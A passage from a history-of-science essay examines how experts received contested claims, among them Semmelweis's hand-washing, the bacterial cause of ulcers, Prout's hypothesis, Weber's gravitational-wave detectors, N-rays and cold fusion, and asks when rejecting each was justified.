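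Lynøe and colleagues also say that many doctors adopted chlorine while rejecting the theory behind it, which suggests that the explanation was harder to accept than the practice. They think Hebra did Semmelweis a disservice by publishing too early, which is a fair point. They also think the much better results of 1848 remained unpublished until 1861, but Wieger had printed them in April 1849.

Semmelweis waited until 1861 to publish his long book, which included attacks on his critics. *Semmelweiss* (1910), a review of a biography that portrays him as a victim of prejudice and jealousy, expresses regret that he did not publicise his results more widely. Doctors had rejected his theory more than ten years before the book appeared, so its tone can't explain their rejection, but his silence left other people to make his case. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* (2019) dismisses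 as a myth the idea that his character was to blame, and points to the conflict with existing theories and a political struggle within the Vienna medical faculty.

That struggle prevented an inquiry into Semmelweis's results. In 1848 Josef Skoda, another professor who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission to examine them. Klein's colleagues left him off the commission. He protested, and the ministry stopped the commission before it could start work. Klein then refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment. He had reason to doubt the early figures, but if he suspected they were due to luck, he should have wanted more data.

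Semmelweis left Vienna in October 1850. By 1854 mortality in the first clinic was back up to 9.1 per cent, although the staff were still supposed to be using chlorine. Semmelweis suspected that his successor's scepticism had encouraged the students to neglect it.

The surviving documents most directly support two of the rival explanations: doubt about what had caused the fall in deaths, and disbelief that so little matter could kill. Kadar and Croft call the first the dominant objection in Europe, but a single editorial and the views of one hostile superior can't establish what most obstetricians thought.

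### How researchers lost interest in stomach bacteria

Marshall's claim that bacteria cause ulcers was not new. Pathologists had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875. In the usual account, Palmer's 1954 study of 1,180 people ended this line of research. His staining method was unsuitable for spiral bacteria. Two researchers who had found such bacteria in ulcer patients had already warned about this problem, and Palmer cited their paper.

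Radomski and colleagues searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study to see whether there was still much research on bacteria for it to end. Four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid" or a related term appeared in 145. Researchers therefore probably abandoned the bacterial theory earlier than is usually thought, at least in English-language work. This also removes the main historical example behind Kevin Zollman's model of scientific communication, in which a misleading result can do harm by spreading too well.

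Researchers had several reasons to look for causes of ulcers other than bacteria. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories couldn't repeat their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought that bacteria reached the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended having the infected teeth and tonsils removed. In the 1940s surgeons began treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which often worked. Doctors also came to associate ulcers with stress, especially after the disease spread among soldiers in the Second World War.

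The search covers only papers from 1943 onwards, so it can't show when interest in bacteria began to fade. But the papers make the neglect look more like a gradual shift towards explanations that came with a treatment, and less like one man's error.

### From Warren's microscope to the 1994 panel

The dates below come mainly from Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, a philosopher's study of how the bacterial theory gained acceptance.

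| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, sees spiral bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach |
| 1981 | Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, starts working with him |
| April 1982 | The bacteria grow in a laboratory dish for the first time |
| October 1982 | Marshall receives the results of their study of 100 patients |
| 1983 | An Australian gastroenterology meeting accepts 59 of 67 abstracts but not Marshall's; *The Lancet* prints letters from Warren and Marshall |
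| 1984 | *The Lancet* publishes the 100-patient study |
| 1985 | Marshall publishes the results of infecting himself |
| 1988 | The Perth group publishes a trial of treatment with an antibiotic |
| 1992 and 1993 | Groups in Houston and Austria publish supporting trials |
| February 1994 | A panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends antibiotics for infected ulcer patients |

Growing the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, took some luck. Laboratory staff had thrown out more than thirty cultures after two days without growth. Over a long Easter weekend they left one in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

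In the study of 100 patients, all 13 people with ulcers of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach, carried the bacterium. The association was strong, but the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Microbiologists traditionally rule out this possibility by giving the microbe to a healthy animal and seeing whether it develops the disease. Marshall tried this with pigs and failed, so he drank a culture himself, after an examination had shown that his stomach was healthy. According to the Lasker Foundation, he told neither his hospital superiors nor his wife beforehand.

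About a week later, Marshall was vomiting and his breath smelled putrid. A sample of his stomach lining showed inflammation (gastritis) and the spiral bacteria. The inflammation cleared up by itself and he never developed an ulcer, despite the title of Weintraub's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (2010). His experiment showed that the bacterium can cause gastritis in a healthy person. It did not settle whether the bacterium causes ulcers, particularly since most infected people never get one.

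### Evidence from eradicating the bacterium

Better evidence came from removing the bacterium and seeing whether the ulcers returned. In 1985 and 1986 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned treatments to 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. Each patient took either cimetidine, which reduces stomach acid, or bismuth, which acts against the bacterium. Each also took either an antibiotic or a dummy pill. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of the patients who were free of the bacterium at ten weeks and in 61 per cent of those still infected. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 21 per cent of the patients without the infection and 84 per cent of those who still had it.

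Critics pointed out that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, perhaps by protecting the stomach lining. It also turns stools black, so patients could guess what they were taking. In the Austrian trial, doctors therefore gave two antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in about 85 per cent of the patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those who also took antibiotics.

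These trials ruled out explanations that Semmelweis could not rule out for his critics. A change in the season or in the severity of the disease would have affected all the groups alike, so it couldn't explain the difference between them. The NIH panel thought the strongest evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers was that they recurred less often after it was eradicated.

### Was ten years slow?

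The panel's recommendation came about ten years after the *Lancet* study, which was quick by historical standards. James Lind reported in 1753 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and according to Lynøe and colleagues the British Navy took more than forty years to act on it.

Researchers needed much of the ten years to find a combination of drugs that reliably killed the bacterium, recruit patients and wait at least a year to see whether their ulcers returned. The panel met only about a year after the Austrian trial had resolved the objection about bismuth. Scepticism still did harm, because more groups could have begun trials in 1984. Up to 10 per cent of people develop an ulcer at some time, and during those years many patients took drugs that eased the disease without curing it.

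The physician Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, disputes the popular belief that dogma and jealousy held back the discovery that bacteria can cause ulcers. He argues that doctors had good evidence for the acid theory, since reducing acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. Doctors also could not easily take samples from a living patient's stomach until flexible endoscopes became widely available in the late 1970s. He adds that doctors were open to infectious explanations, since they accepted new infectious causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and AIDS in the same period.

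Atwood's comparison with other infections is less convincing than his other points, because doctors had no established explanation or treatment for AIDS that a microbe would displace. Gastroenterologists resisted Marshall but did not shut him out. Good Morning America quotes one of the sceptics, Walter Peterson, who remembered that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". When Marshall was a trainee, a meeting rejected his abstract along with seven others, but a leading journal printed his letter the same year. Bacteriologists soon confirmed that the microbe existed, and researchers who doubted that it caused ulcers could run their own trials.

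### The Greek doctor who asked for a trial

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, had much worse luck. In 1958 he decided that an infection causes ulcers. By trial and error he developed a pill containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. Atwood retells his story from a chapter by two writers who plainly sympathise with Lykoudis.

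In 1966 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper. Greek regulators repeatedly refused to approve the pill, and drug companies weren't interested. In 1967 he wrote to the minister of health to propose that eminent professors treat 100 ulcer patients at a state hospital, half with his pill and half with the usual treatment. He said he could understand the refusal to approve his medicine, but not "their refusal to test it". The authorities turned him down again. The following year the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing and advertising an unapproved drug. He died in 1980.

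Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but he also explains why a careful official might have taken Lykoudis for a quack. Lykoudis had never seen or grown the bacterium he blamed, and he relied on grateful patients for evidence, as promoters of worthless cures do. Unproven theories of infection had also done great harm. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists who believed that bacteria caused insanity removed their patients' teeth, and sometimes their colons.

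These were good reasons to withhold approval, but also to run the trial. It would have taken one hospital and about a year, and doctors could already confirm by X-ray whether an ulcer had healed. In the later Perth trial, the relapse rate was 63 percentage points higher in patients who still had the infection than in those who did not. Even half that difference would have shown up clearly in two groups of 50. Nobody knows whether his pill worked that well, because no one tested it. His notes cover thousands of patients but don't give the outcome for each. A count of relapses in even a few hundred of them would have been more persuasive than testimonials and might have made officials curious.

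## Right conclusions drawn from wrong evidence

Lykoudis correctly believed that an infection causes ulcers, but the officials who doubted him were right that his patients' gratitude did not prove it. Critics who reject a bad argument for a true conclusion are mistaken only if they treat the argument's failure as proof that the conclusion is false. The English physician William Prout and the American physicist Joseph Weber are harder to judge, because later discoveries resemble their claims without confirming their reasons for making them.

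### Prout's whole numbers

Early nineteenth-century chemists could not weigh an atom, but they could compare the weights of different elements' atoms by measuring how much of each element combined with another. In 1815 Prout anonymously published a paper that gave the elements' weights as whole multiples of hydrogen's. In a correction the next year, he added that hydrogen might be the "first matter" that makes up all the other elements.

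His evidence was weak. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated edition of both papers, explains that he got his figures largely by selecting and rounding other chemists' results. On his scale hydrogen weighed 1.25 and calcium 25, exactly twenty times as much. Published analyses gave 25.1 and 25.4 for calcium, and he used the first. He rounded phosphorus from 17.4 to 17.5, although some of his own experiments gave values closer to 20. To make chlorine 36 times as heavy as hydrogen, he first raised the measured density of hydrochloric acid gas, arguing that similar measurements of other gases had come out too low.

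A 1 per cent error in his analysis of potassium could have put its weight anywhere from 39 to 41 times that of hydrogen. With so much leeway, Prout could have found whole numbers whatever the true weights were. His table was weak evidence for the rule, but it did justify the more careful measurements he had asked other chemists to make.

They did so for the next 45 years. Thomas Thomson of Glasgow published supporting results in 1825, but they were so flawed that Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the foremost analyst of the time, thought it kindest to forget them. In the 1840s the Swiss chemist Charles Marignac found that chlorine weighed about 35.5 and suggested halving Prout's unit. Jean-Baptiste Dumas later reduced it to a quarter of its original size. Each change made the rule easier to satisfy and so less informative. With quarters allowed, any possible weight would be within 0.125 of a value that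 fit the rule.

The Belgian chemist Jean Stas recalled in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) that he had started with "an almost absolute confidence" in the rule. He measured the same element by several routes, for example lead through its combinations with nitrogen and with sulphur, so that an error in one method would show up as a disagreement with another. Some of his results fitted the rule, but others could not be reconciled with it. By his figures, for instance, four hydrogen atoms weighed 4.02, where the rule required exactly 4. He ended by calling the rule "a pure illusion".

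### Why chlorine weighs 35.45

Stas's figures were good, but he wrongly assumed, as Prout's supporters did, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell defended this assumption in 1871, arguing that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, someone could separate them. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, but the theories he built on this idea failed.

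The answer came from research on radioactivity. From about 1910 Frederick Soddy and others found atoms that differed in weight but behaved identically in chemical reactions. Soddy named them isotopes. Around 1920 Francis Aston bent beams of charged atoms with electric and magnetic fields, which sorts them by mass, and found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture too. About 75.8 per cent of its atoms have a mass of 34.97 and 24.2 per cent a mass of 36.97, on a scale where the commonest carbon atom is exactly 12. The average is

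0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 = 35.45

Each isotope's atomic weight is close to a whole number, but the average is not. Chemical purification could never change the average, because both isotopes go through every reaction together. Soddy compared the nineteenth-century chemists' work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. This was a little unfair, because in 1914 Theodore Richards at Harvard used the same kind of careful weighing to show that lead from uranium ores is lighter than ordinary lead, which was early evidence for isotopes.

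Much of Prout's version is still false. Natural chlorine does not weigh 36 times as much as hydrogen. Atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, and only the proton is a hydrogen nucleus. Even a single isotope's weight is not an exact multiple of hydrogen's, since 35 hydrogen atoms weigh 35.27, about 0.3 more than an atom of the lighter chlorine isotope. The difference corresponds to the energy that holds the nucleus together. Marignac had suggested something similar in 1860, that the parts of an atom might not keep their full weight after combining.

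### Lakatos on Prout

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used Prout's theory to attack what he called naive falsificationism, the view that scientists should abandon a theory once a well-supported result contradicts it. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he cited its fall and revival as an example of how the contradicting result can itself depend on a mistake. In his longer essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argued that there "never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme".

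Lakatos took liberties with the history. He wrote that Prout knew of many exceptions to his rule and blamed impure samples, then admitted in a footnote that Prout had denied there were any. His main point still holds, because it concerns whether chemists should have kept working on the rule, but it does not show that anyone should have believed the rule in 1860. Lakatos also conceded that the solution came from a distant line of research, so Prout's followers would probably not have found it by persisting longer.

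The case for some version of the idea improved before anyone knew about isotopes. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the probability of atomic weights falling as close to whole numbers as they do, if only chance were involved, was no more than about one in a thousand. Chemists who still dismissed the pattern as a coincidence after that had a weaker position than Stas had in 1860.

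### Weber's aluminium bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which alternately stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, at the University of Maryland, began trying to detect them around 1960. He hung aluminium cylinders weighing over a tonne in vacuum tanks and glued crystals around their middles that produce a voltage when strained. Each cylinder naturally vibrates about 1,660 times per second, so a short burst of gravitational waves near that frequency should leave it vibrating slightly more strongly.

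According to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017), the crystals had to detect changes in length of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Heat alone moves the ends of a bar by a similar distance. Weber looked for moments when two distant bars jumped at the same time, because heat and local disturbances should affect each bar separately. In 1969 he announced coincidences between bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) puts the bars about 1,000 kilometres apart and reports that Weber thought the probability that all the coincidences were accidental was almost zero.

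In 1970 Weber reported that the pulses seemed to come from the centre of our galaxy. To produce a millisecond pulse just strong enough for his bars to detect, a source at that distance radiating equally in all directions would have to turn roughly 20 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves. At one pulse a day, the galaxy would use up its stars in about ten million years, a thousandth of its present age. The astrophysicists Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees pointed out that if the galaxy were losing mass very quickly, its gravity would also weaken and its stars would drift outwards. The energy objection was serious but not conclusive, because a nearer source, or one that sent its waves out in a narrow beam, would need less energy.

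Many groups of physicists then decided to build their own detectors, according to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016).

### Failed replications and errors in the analysis

None of the other groups could confirm Weber's signals. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes several of the attempts. Tony Tyson at Bell Laboratories observed for three months with a more sensitive detector and recorded no events. His bar resonated at 710 cycles per second, so a defender of Weber could say it was tuned to the wrong frequency. That objection did not apply to James Levine and Richard Garwin's bar at IBM, which resonated at 1,695, close to Weber's frequency. It recorded one pulse in six months, most likely noise. Groups in Moscow, Rochester, Munich and Glasgow also failed to confirm the signals.

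Meanwhile, critics were finding mistakes in how Weber handled his data. David Douglass of the University of Rochester discovered an error in Weber's computer program that had produced false coincidences. Weber had also reported coincidences between his own bar and Douglass's, but the two laboratories had labelled their recordings in different time zones. According to Nautilus, the matching data had been recorded four hours apart. This mistake was especially damaging because it showed that Weber's method could find coincidences that no gravitational wave could have caused.

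Weber also had to choose how large a jump counted as a pulse. Levine and Garwin simulated pure noise on a computer and showed that someone who tried several thresholds and kept the best one could produce a peak like Weber's. His evidence had the same weakness as Prout's table, since his method could yield a positive result whether or not the claim was true.

### The experimenters' regress

By 1975 almost everyone in the field agreed that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. Harry Collins, who had interviewed the physicists during the dispute, doubted that the experiments alone could have settled it. A group that found nothing might have shown that there were no strong waves, or built a bad detector. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises this problem, which Collins called the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus,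 but a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result. When scientists disagree about what the result should be, they cannot use it to check the apparatus.

He argued that people escape it by reaching an agreement that the experiments do not force on them. According to a Cardiff University summary of his work, Garwin played a large part in this. Other groups had published their negative results cautiously, acknowledging that they might have lacked skill. Garwin was the first to state in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and others then became more outspoken.

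The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration offers a way out of the circle. An experimenter can apply an electrical force of known strength to the bar and see whether the equipment registers it. This tests the detector without assuming anything about how many gravitational waves reach Earth. Weber's critics did this, and their way of processing the data picked out the test pulses better than his did. Weber answered that real signals might have a different shape from the test pulses. Some of the critics then processed their own data by his method and still found nothing.

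Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes Collins as holding that calibration cannot validate a result by itself. Collins is right that it depends on an assumption, in this case that an electrical push moves the bar as a gravitational wave would. He thought Weber could have held out longer by rejecting that assumption. But Weber would then have needed a reason why a wave should affect aluminium differently from other forces, and early calibrations had even used the gravitational pull of a second moving mass. In 1984 Weber proposed a theory in which bars respond to waves far more strongly than physicists had calculated, but it persuaded few of them.

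Franklin better explains why the physicists were justified in rejecting Weber's claim, while Collins helps explain when they began to reject it openly. Garwin's bluntness would have been a poor reason to reject it if the detectors at IBM, Bell Laboratories and elsewhere had been picking up pulses.

### What LIGO detected

On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory that measures distances with lasers, recorded a gravitational wave from two black holes that had merged over a billion light years away. At its peak the wave changed lengths by about one part in 10²¹. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* puts the sensitivity of Weber's design at roughly one part in 10¹⁶ for millisecond pulses, so LIGO had to detect a change about 100,000 times smaller. At a given frequency, a wave's energy is proportional to the square of this change, so a wave that weak carries about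 one ten-billionth of the energy of the weakest wave Weber could have detected. Most of the 2015 signal was also far below the frequency at which his bars rang.

Weber's 1969 claim that strong gravitational-wave pulses were arriving often was false, and LIGO's success does not vindicate it. His critics disputed that claim, but they also expected gravitational waves to exist, as general relativity predicts, and several spent years looking for them. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that laser detectors far more sensitive than any bar detector also found no events of the size he reported.

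Weber still did a great deal for the field. Hardly anyone had tried to detect gravitational waves before him, and his announcements led twelve groups to run bars at room temperature between the 1960s and the 1980s. Other groups cooled their bars to reduce thermal vibration, and *Primordial backgrounds of relic gravitons* (2019) credits bar detectors with the first direct limits on a background of gravitational waves. Ronald Drever, whose Glasgow group had failed to confirm Weber's signals, turned to lasers and co-founded LIGO. LIGO also kept Weber's safeguard of comparing two distant instruments.

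### Scoring conclusion, evidence and mechanism separately

People who call a dismissed scientist vindicated often mean only that some part of the claim resembles what specialists now believe. A fairer test scores three things separately:

- **Conclusion:** is the claim true in the form that opponents denied? "Gravitational waves exist" is too broad for Weber, because his opponents agreed with it.
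- **Evidence:** did the observations offered at the time support the conclusion, or would they have looked much the same if it had been false?
- **Mechanism:** was the proposed explanation right?

| Claimant | Conclusion | Evidence | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prout | Partly right: single isotopes come within about 1 per cent of whole multiples of hydrogen, but chlorine and many other natural elements do not | Poor: he selected, adjusted and rounded his figures | Partly right: all nuclei share the same building blocks, but hydrogen supplies only one of the two kinds |
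| Weber | Wrong: strong pulses do not arrive often | Poor: his method found coincidences where there could be none | Wrong for his signals, although a strong enough wave would make a bar ring |
| Wegener | Right: continents move | Good on rocks and fossils, bad on Greenland | Wrong |
| Semmelweis | Mostly right: disinfecting hands prevents most childbed fever | Weak in the first reports, strong by the end of 1848 | Partly right: hands carry the cause, but it is living microbes |

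The evidence column matters most for judging the critics, because they had to assess the case as it was presented to them. Stas had good grounds for rejecting Prout's rule as Prout stated it, and Garwin had good grounds for rejecting the pulses Weber reported.

It is easy to credit fringe theorists with too many right conclusions. Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus is hot, for instance, but that shouldn't count as a right conclusion here, because the main claim in dispute was that Venus had been a comet.

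## N-rays and cold fusion, which were tested and rejected

Physicists took about five years to reject Weber's pulses, partly because each group that wanted to check them had to build a detector first. N-rays and cold fusion were easier to test because many laboratories already owned the equipment. Most specialists had made up their minds about each claim within about a year and a half.

### Judging a faint light by eye

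In early 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, was trying to find out whether X-rays are polarised, meaning that they vibrate in a preferred direction. He used a weak electric spark as a detector and watched for changes in its brightness. *An Investigation of N-Rays*, by Ramsey and Haseman, describes how his claims developed and then reports their own attempt to repeat his experiments. On 23 February Blondlot reported in a paper that X-rays are polarised. By 23 March he had decided that some other kind of ray was affecting the spark, and in May he announced that an ordinary gas lamp gave it off. He named the rays N-rays, after Nancy.

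Blondlot later also used a phosphorescent screen, which the rays supposedly made slightly brighter. With either detector, the observer sat in the dark and judged whether a barely visible light had changed. A faint light seems to brighten and fade as the eyes adapt or shift, and the observers usually knew when the rays were supposed to be present.

Many people nevertheless saw what Blondlot saw. The Spectator (1907) counts 176 original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906, and names Charpentier and Becquerel among those who confirmed them. But these confirmations added little to the evidence, because researchers who copied Blondlot's method also copied its weakness. Most of the confirmations came from France, while leading physicists in Britain and Germany could not see the effect. The idea of a new ray was not strange in itself, since physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity less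 than ten years earlier.

### Wood removes the prism

The American physicist Robert Wood had also failed to see N-rays, and in September 1904 he visited Blondlot's laboratory. He described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Skeptic reprints. Wood could not see the light change, so he offered to block the rays with his hand at moments he chose and have the observers say when he was doing it. Their answers were unrelated to his movements.

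In another experiment, an aluminium prism was meant to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer located the bright places in the spectrum by moving a thin phosphorescent strip across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bright places in the same positions. Wood also swapped a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, for a piece of wood of the same shape, and this made no difference either.

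*Nature* printed the letter on 29 September, and a French translation appeared within a month. According to the historian Mary Jo Nye, quoted in *Skeptic*, only one more confirming account reached the French Academy of Sciences. Blondlot did not give up, but when a French journal proposed that he identify which of several sealed boxes contained a source of the rays, he declined in 1906, saying the phenomena were too delicate. The following year the French psychologist Henri Piéron published an analysis of the episode, which *The Spectator* welcomed as an admission that the British and German critics had been right.

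A simple blind test would have kept French scientists from accepting N-rays too early. A colleague could have tossed a coin to decide whether to block the rays, and an observer who was only guessing would have had about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Irving Langmuir, the chemist whose theory of adsorption had overshadowed Polanyi's, later made N-rays a leading example of what he called pathological science.

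### A jar of heavy water

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann of Southampton and Stanley Pons of Utah, announced in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases a great deal of energy. It powers the Sun, where it happens at millions of degrees.

Physics Today (1989) compares Fleischmann and Pons's apparatus to something from a first-year chemistry laboratory. A thin piece of palladium, surrounded by platinum wire, stood in a glass jar of heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. An electric current split the water and drove deuterium into the palladium, which absorbs hydrogen very well. Fleischmann and Pons thought this brought some of the deuterium nuclei close enough to fuse, because they measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry.

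The German chemists Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters had made a similar claim in the 1920s. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the Energy Research Advisory Board's report to the US Department of Energy, describes their announcement that hydrogen had turned into helium inside palladium. They later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

Physicists had a strong theoretical objection to the new claim. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and have to come within about 10⁻⁵ nanometres to fuse. In palladium they are about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in ordinary deuterium gas. The panel calculated that a mass of that gas as heavy as the Sun would produce one fusion a year.

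### How many neutrons a watt of fusion produces

Even someone who distrusted the theory could check the claim by looking for what fusion leaves behind. Two deuterium nuclei nearly always fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), and the other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a cell that produces one watt by fusion needs

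1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

About half of deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron, so fusion producing one watt of heat would emit more than 800 billion neutrons a second. Without shielding, they would give anyone standing a metre away a fatal dose of radiation within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

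Supporters suggested that fusion in a metal might release its energy as vibrations of the metal's atoms. The panel answered that this would still produce helium or tritium, at around a trillion atoms a second for each watt. At the time, nobody had found helium in the electrodes, and the tritium that some groups reported was far too little.

### Thirteen groups against five

Scientists around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. By November the panel had collected published or forthcoming papers from 18 groups that had measured heat. Five, including groups at Stanford and Texas A&M, reported excess heat, and 13 did not. The British laboratory at Harwell ran 11 cells for up to 33 days and compared them with 14 control cells. Sandia National Laboratories ran cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June summary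 for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989).

The panel's table lists no control experiments for Fleischmann and Pons, such as a cell filled with ordinary water. The groups that reported heat could not produce it reliably, and other laboratories that tested their complete cells or materials mostly found nothing. Panel members visited several sites but never saw a cell that was reportedly producing excess heat at the time.

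Measuring the heat was also harder than it looked. In an open cell, some of the electrical energy splits the water and leaves with the gas. The experimenter calculates this loss as 1.527 volts times the current and allows for it in the energy balance. If some of the gas recombines inside the cell, its energy stays there as heat, and the experimenter counts it twice. At 5 volts and 1 amp, for example, the cell takes in 5 watts and the allowance is about 1.5 watts. If a third of the gas recombined, the cell would seem to produce half a watt of excess heat, or 10 per cent of the input. Most of the claimed excesses were smaller than the full allowance. Closed cells avoid the problem by recombining all the gas, and most of the experimenters who used them found no excess.

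The panel estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on these experiments. The Department of Energy's own laboratories spent about $1 million a month for three or four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. This was a reasonable price for checking a possible new source of energy. Pons and Fleischmann had asked Congress for $25 million for a research centre before anyone had settled whether the effect existed. The US patent office later relied on the failed replications as evidence in *Swartz*.

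### The reviews of 1989 and 2004

The panel had 23 members, mostly chemists and physicists, and was led by the nuclear chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey. Its members included Richard Garwin, who had helped to refute Weber, and Mark Wrighton of MIT, who led one of the 13 groups that had found no excess heat. It included none of the leaders of the five groups that had reported excess heat, and supporters of cold fusion could fairly object to that imbalance.

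The panel's conclusions were more cautious than its membership might suggest. The members found no convincing evidence that the heat came from a nuclear process, but did not say that every claim had been disproved. They explained that supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons". Collins had found the same problem in the dispute over Weber's bars. The panel opposed a special research programme but favoured modest support for careful experiments. In March 1990, the department accepted this advice in its *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990) and said it would remain open to good proposals.

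In late 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Department of Energy to review the evidence again. The department recruited 18 reviewers, of whom nine commented by post and nine attended a day of presentations by six research groups. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records that the reviewers split about evenly on whether cells produced excess power. But two thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions thought it inconclusive, and only one found it convincing. The researchers had found helium in five of 16 cells that seemed to produce heat, but at levels barely above the background, so it could have come from air leaking in.

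Most of the reviewers, including some who accepted that there was excess power, said the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade. None wanted a dedicated federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals.

### Google's programme and the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Google funded a new investigation from 2015 to 2018, which cost about $10 million according to *Google funds cold fusion research*. Researchers at several North American universities and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried three approaches. They loaded palladium with as much deuterium as they could, heated metal powders in hydrogen, and bombarded metal with pulses of charged deuterium gas. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) wrote that the earlier rejection might have been premature, but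 they found no evidence of the effect.

Their null result is incomplete. In the 1990s, Michael McKubre of SRI International reported excess heat, but only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. In Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, Curtis Berlinguette explains that this state is unstable and hard to hold long enough for reliable measurements. His team therefore concluded that scepticism was justified but that nobody could yet rule out the effect.

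The US government later funded a programme of the kind that both reviews had opposed. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, ran it from 2023 to 2025, according to a NASA timeline. Ventura (2026) puts the department's initiative at $10 million in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, an article on a website for unconventional science. LENR stands for low-energy nuclear reactions, the name many researchers now prefer for cold fusion.

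In August 2025 Berlinguette's group published a different kind of experiment in *Nature*. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes the apparatus as a benchtop particle accelerator and electrochemical reactor. The accelerator fires deuterium at a palladium target, where some of it fuses with deuterium already inside. An electrochemical cell behind the target supplies more deuterium, which raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent on average. According to Nature Asia, the device produces about a billionth of a watt of fusion power from 15 watts of electricity.

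This is ordinary fusion at a tiny rate, with the beam supplying the energy that brings the nuclei together, so it does not confirm the 1989 claim. A billionth of a watt corresponds to fewer than a thousand neutrons a second, which a detector can count, but the heat would be far too small to notice. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, the science writer Philip Ball still considers the team vindicated in having looked, citing their argument that the behaviour of hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was not real.

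A more puzzling result followed in July 2026. With funding from ARPA-E, researchers at Berkeley fired slower deuterium beams at palladium and titanium foils. Theory predicts that fusion becomes much rarer as the beam slows down. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) reports that the rate instead levels off below 2.5 thousand electronvolts. The paper, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025), first released in December 2025, reports rates more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei. The predicted rate at such energies is close to zero, so even a very low measured rate can produce a ratio that large. At 2.5 thousand electronvolts, each particle in the beam also has about 100,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature.

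The researchers suggest that electrons around defects in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. Konrad Czerski, a physicist in Szczecin whose group had already seen a similar levelling-off, told Physics World that the deuterium is fusing at ordinary thermal energies. This would be closer to what Fleischmann and Pons claimed. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) supports him with measurements of the protons that fusion releases. Some had the same energy whatever the beam's speed, as they should if the fusing nuclei were nearly at rest. According to the paper, however, the detector could not clearly separate these protons from the others. Nobody in this dispute has measured useful heat.

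### When is it fair to stop?

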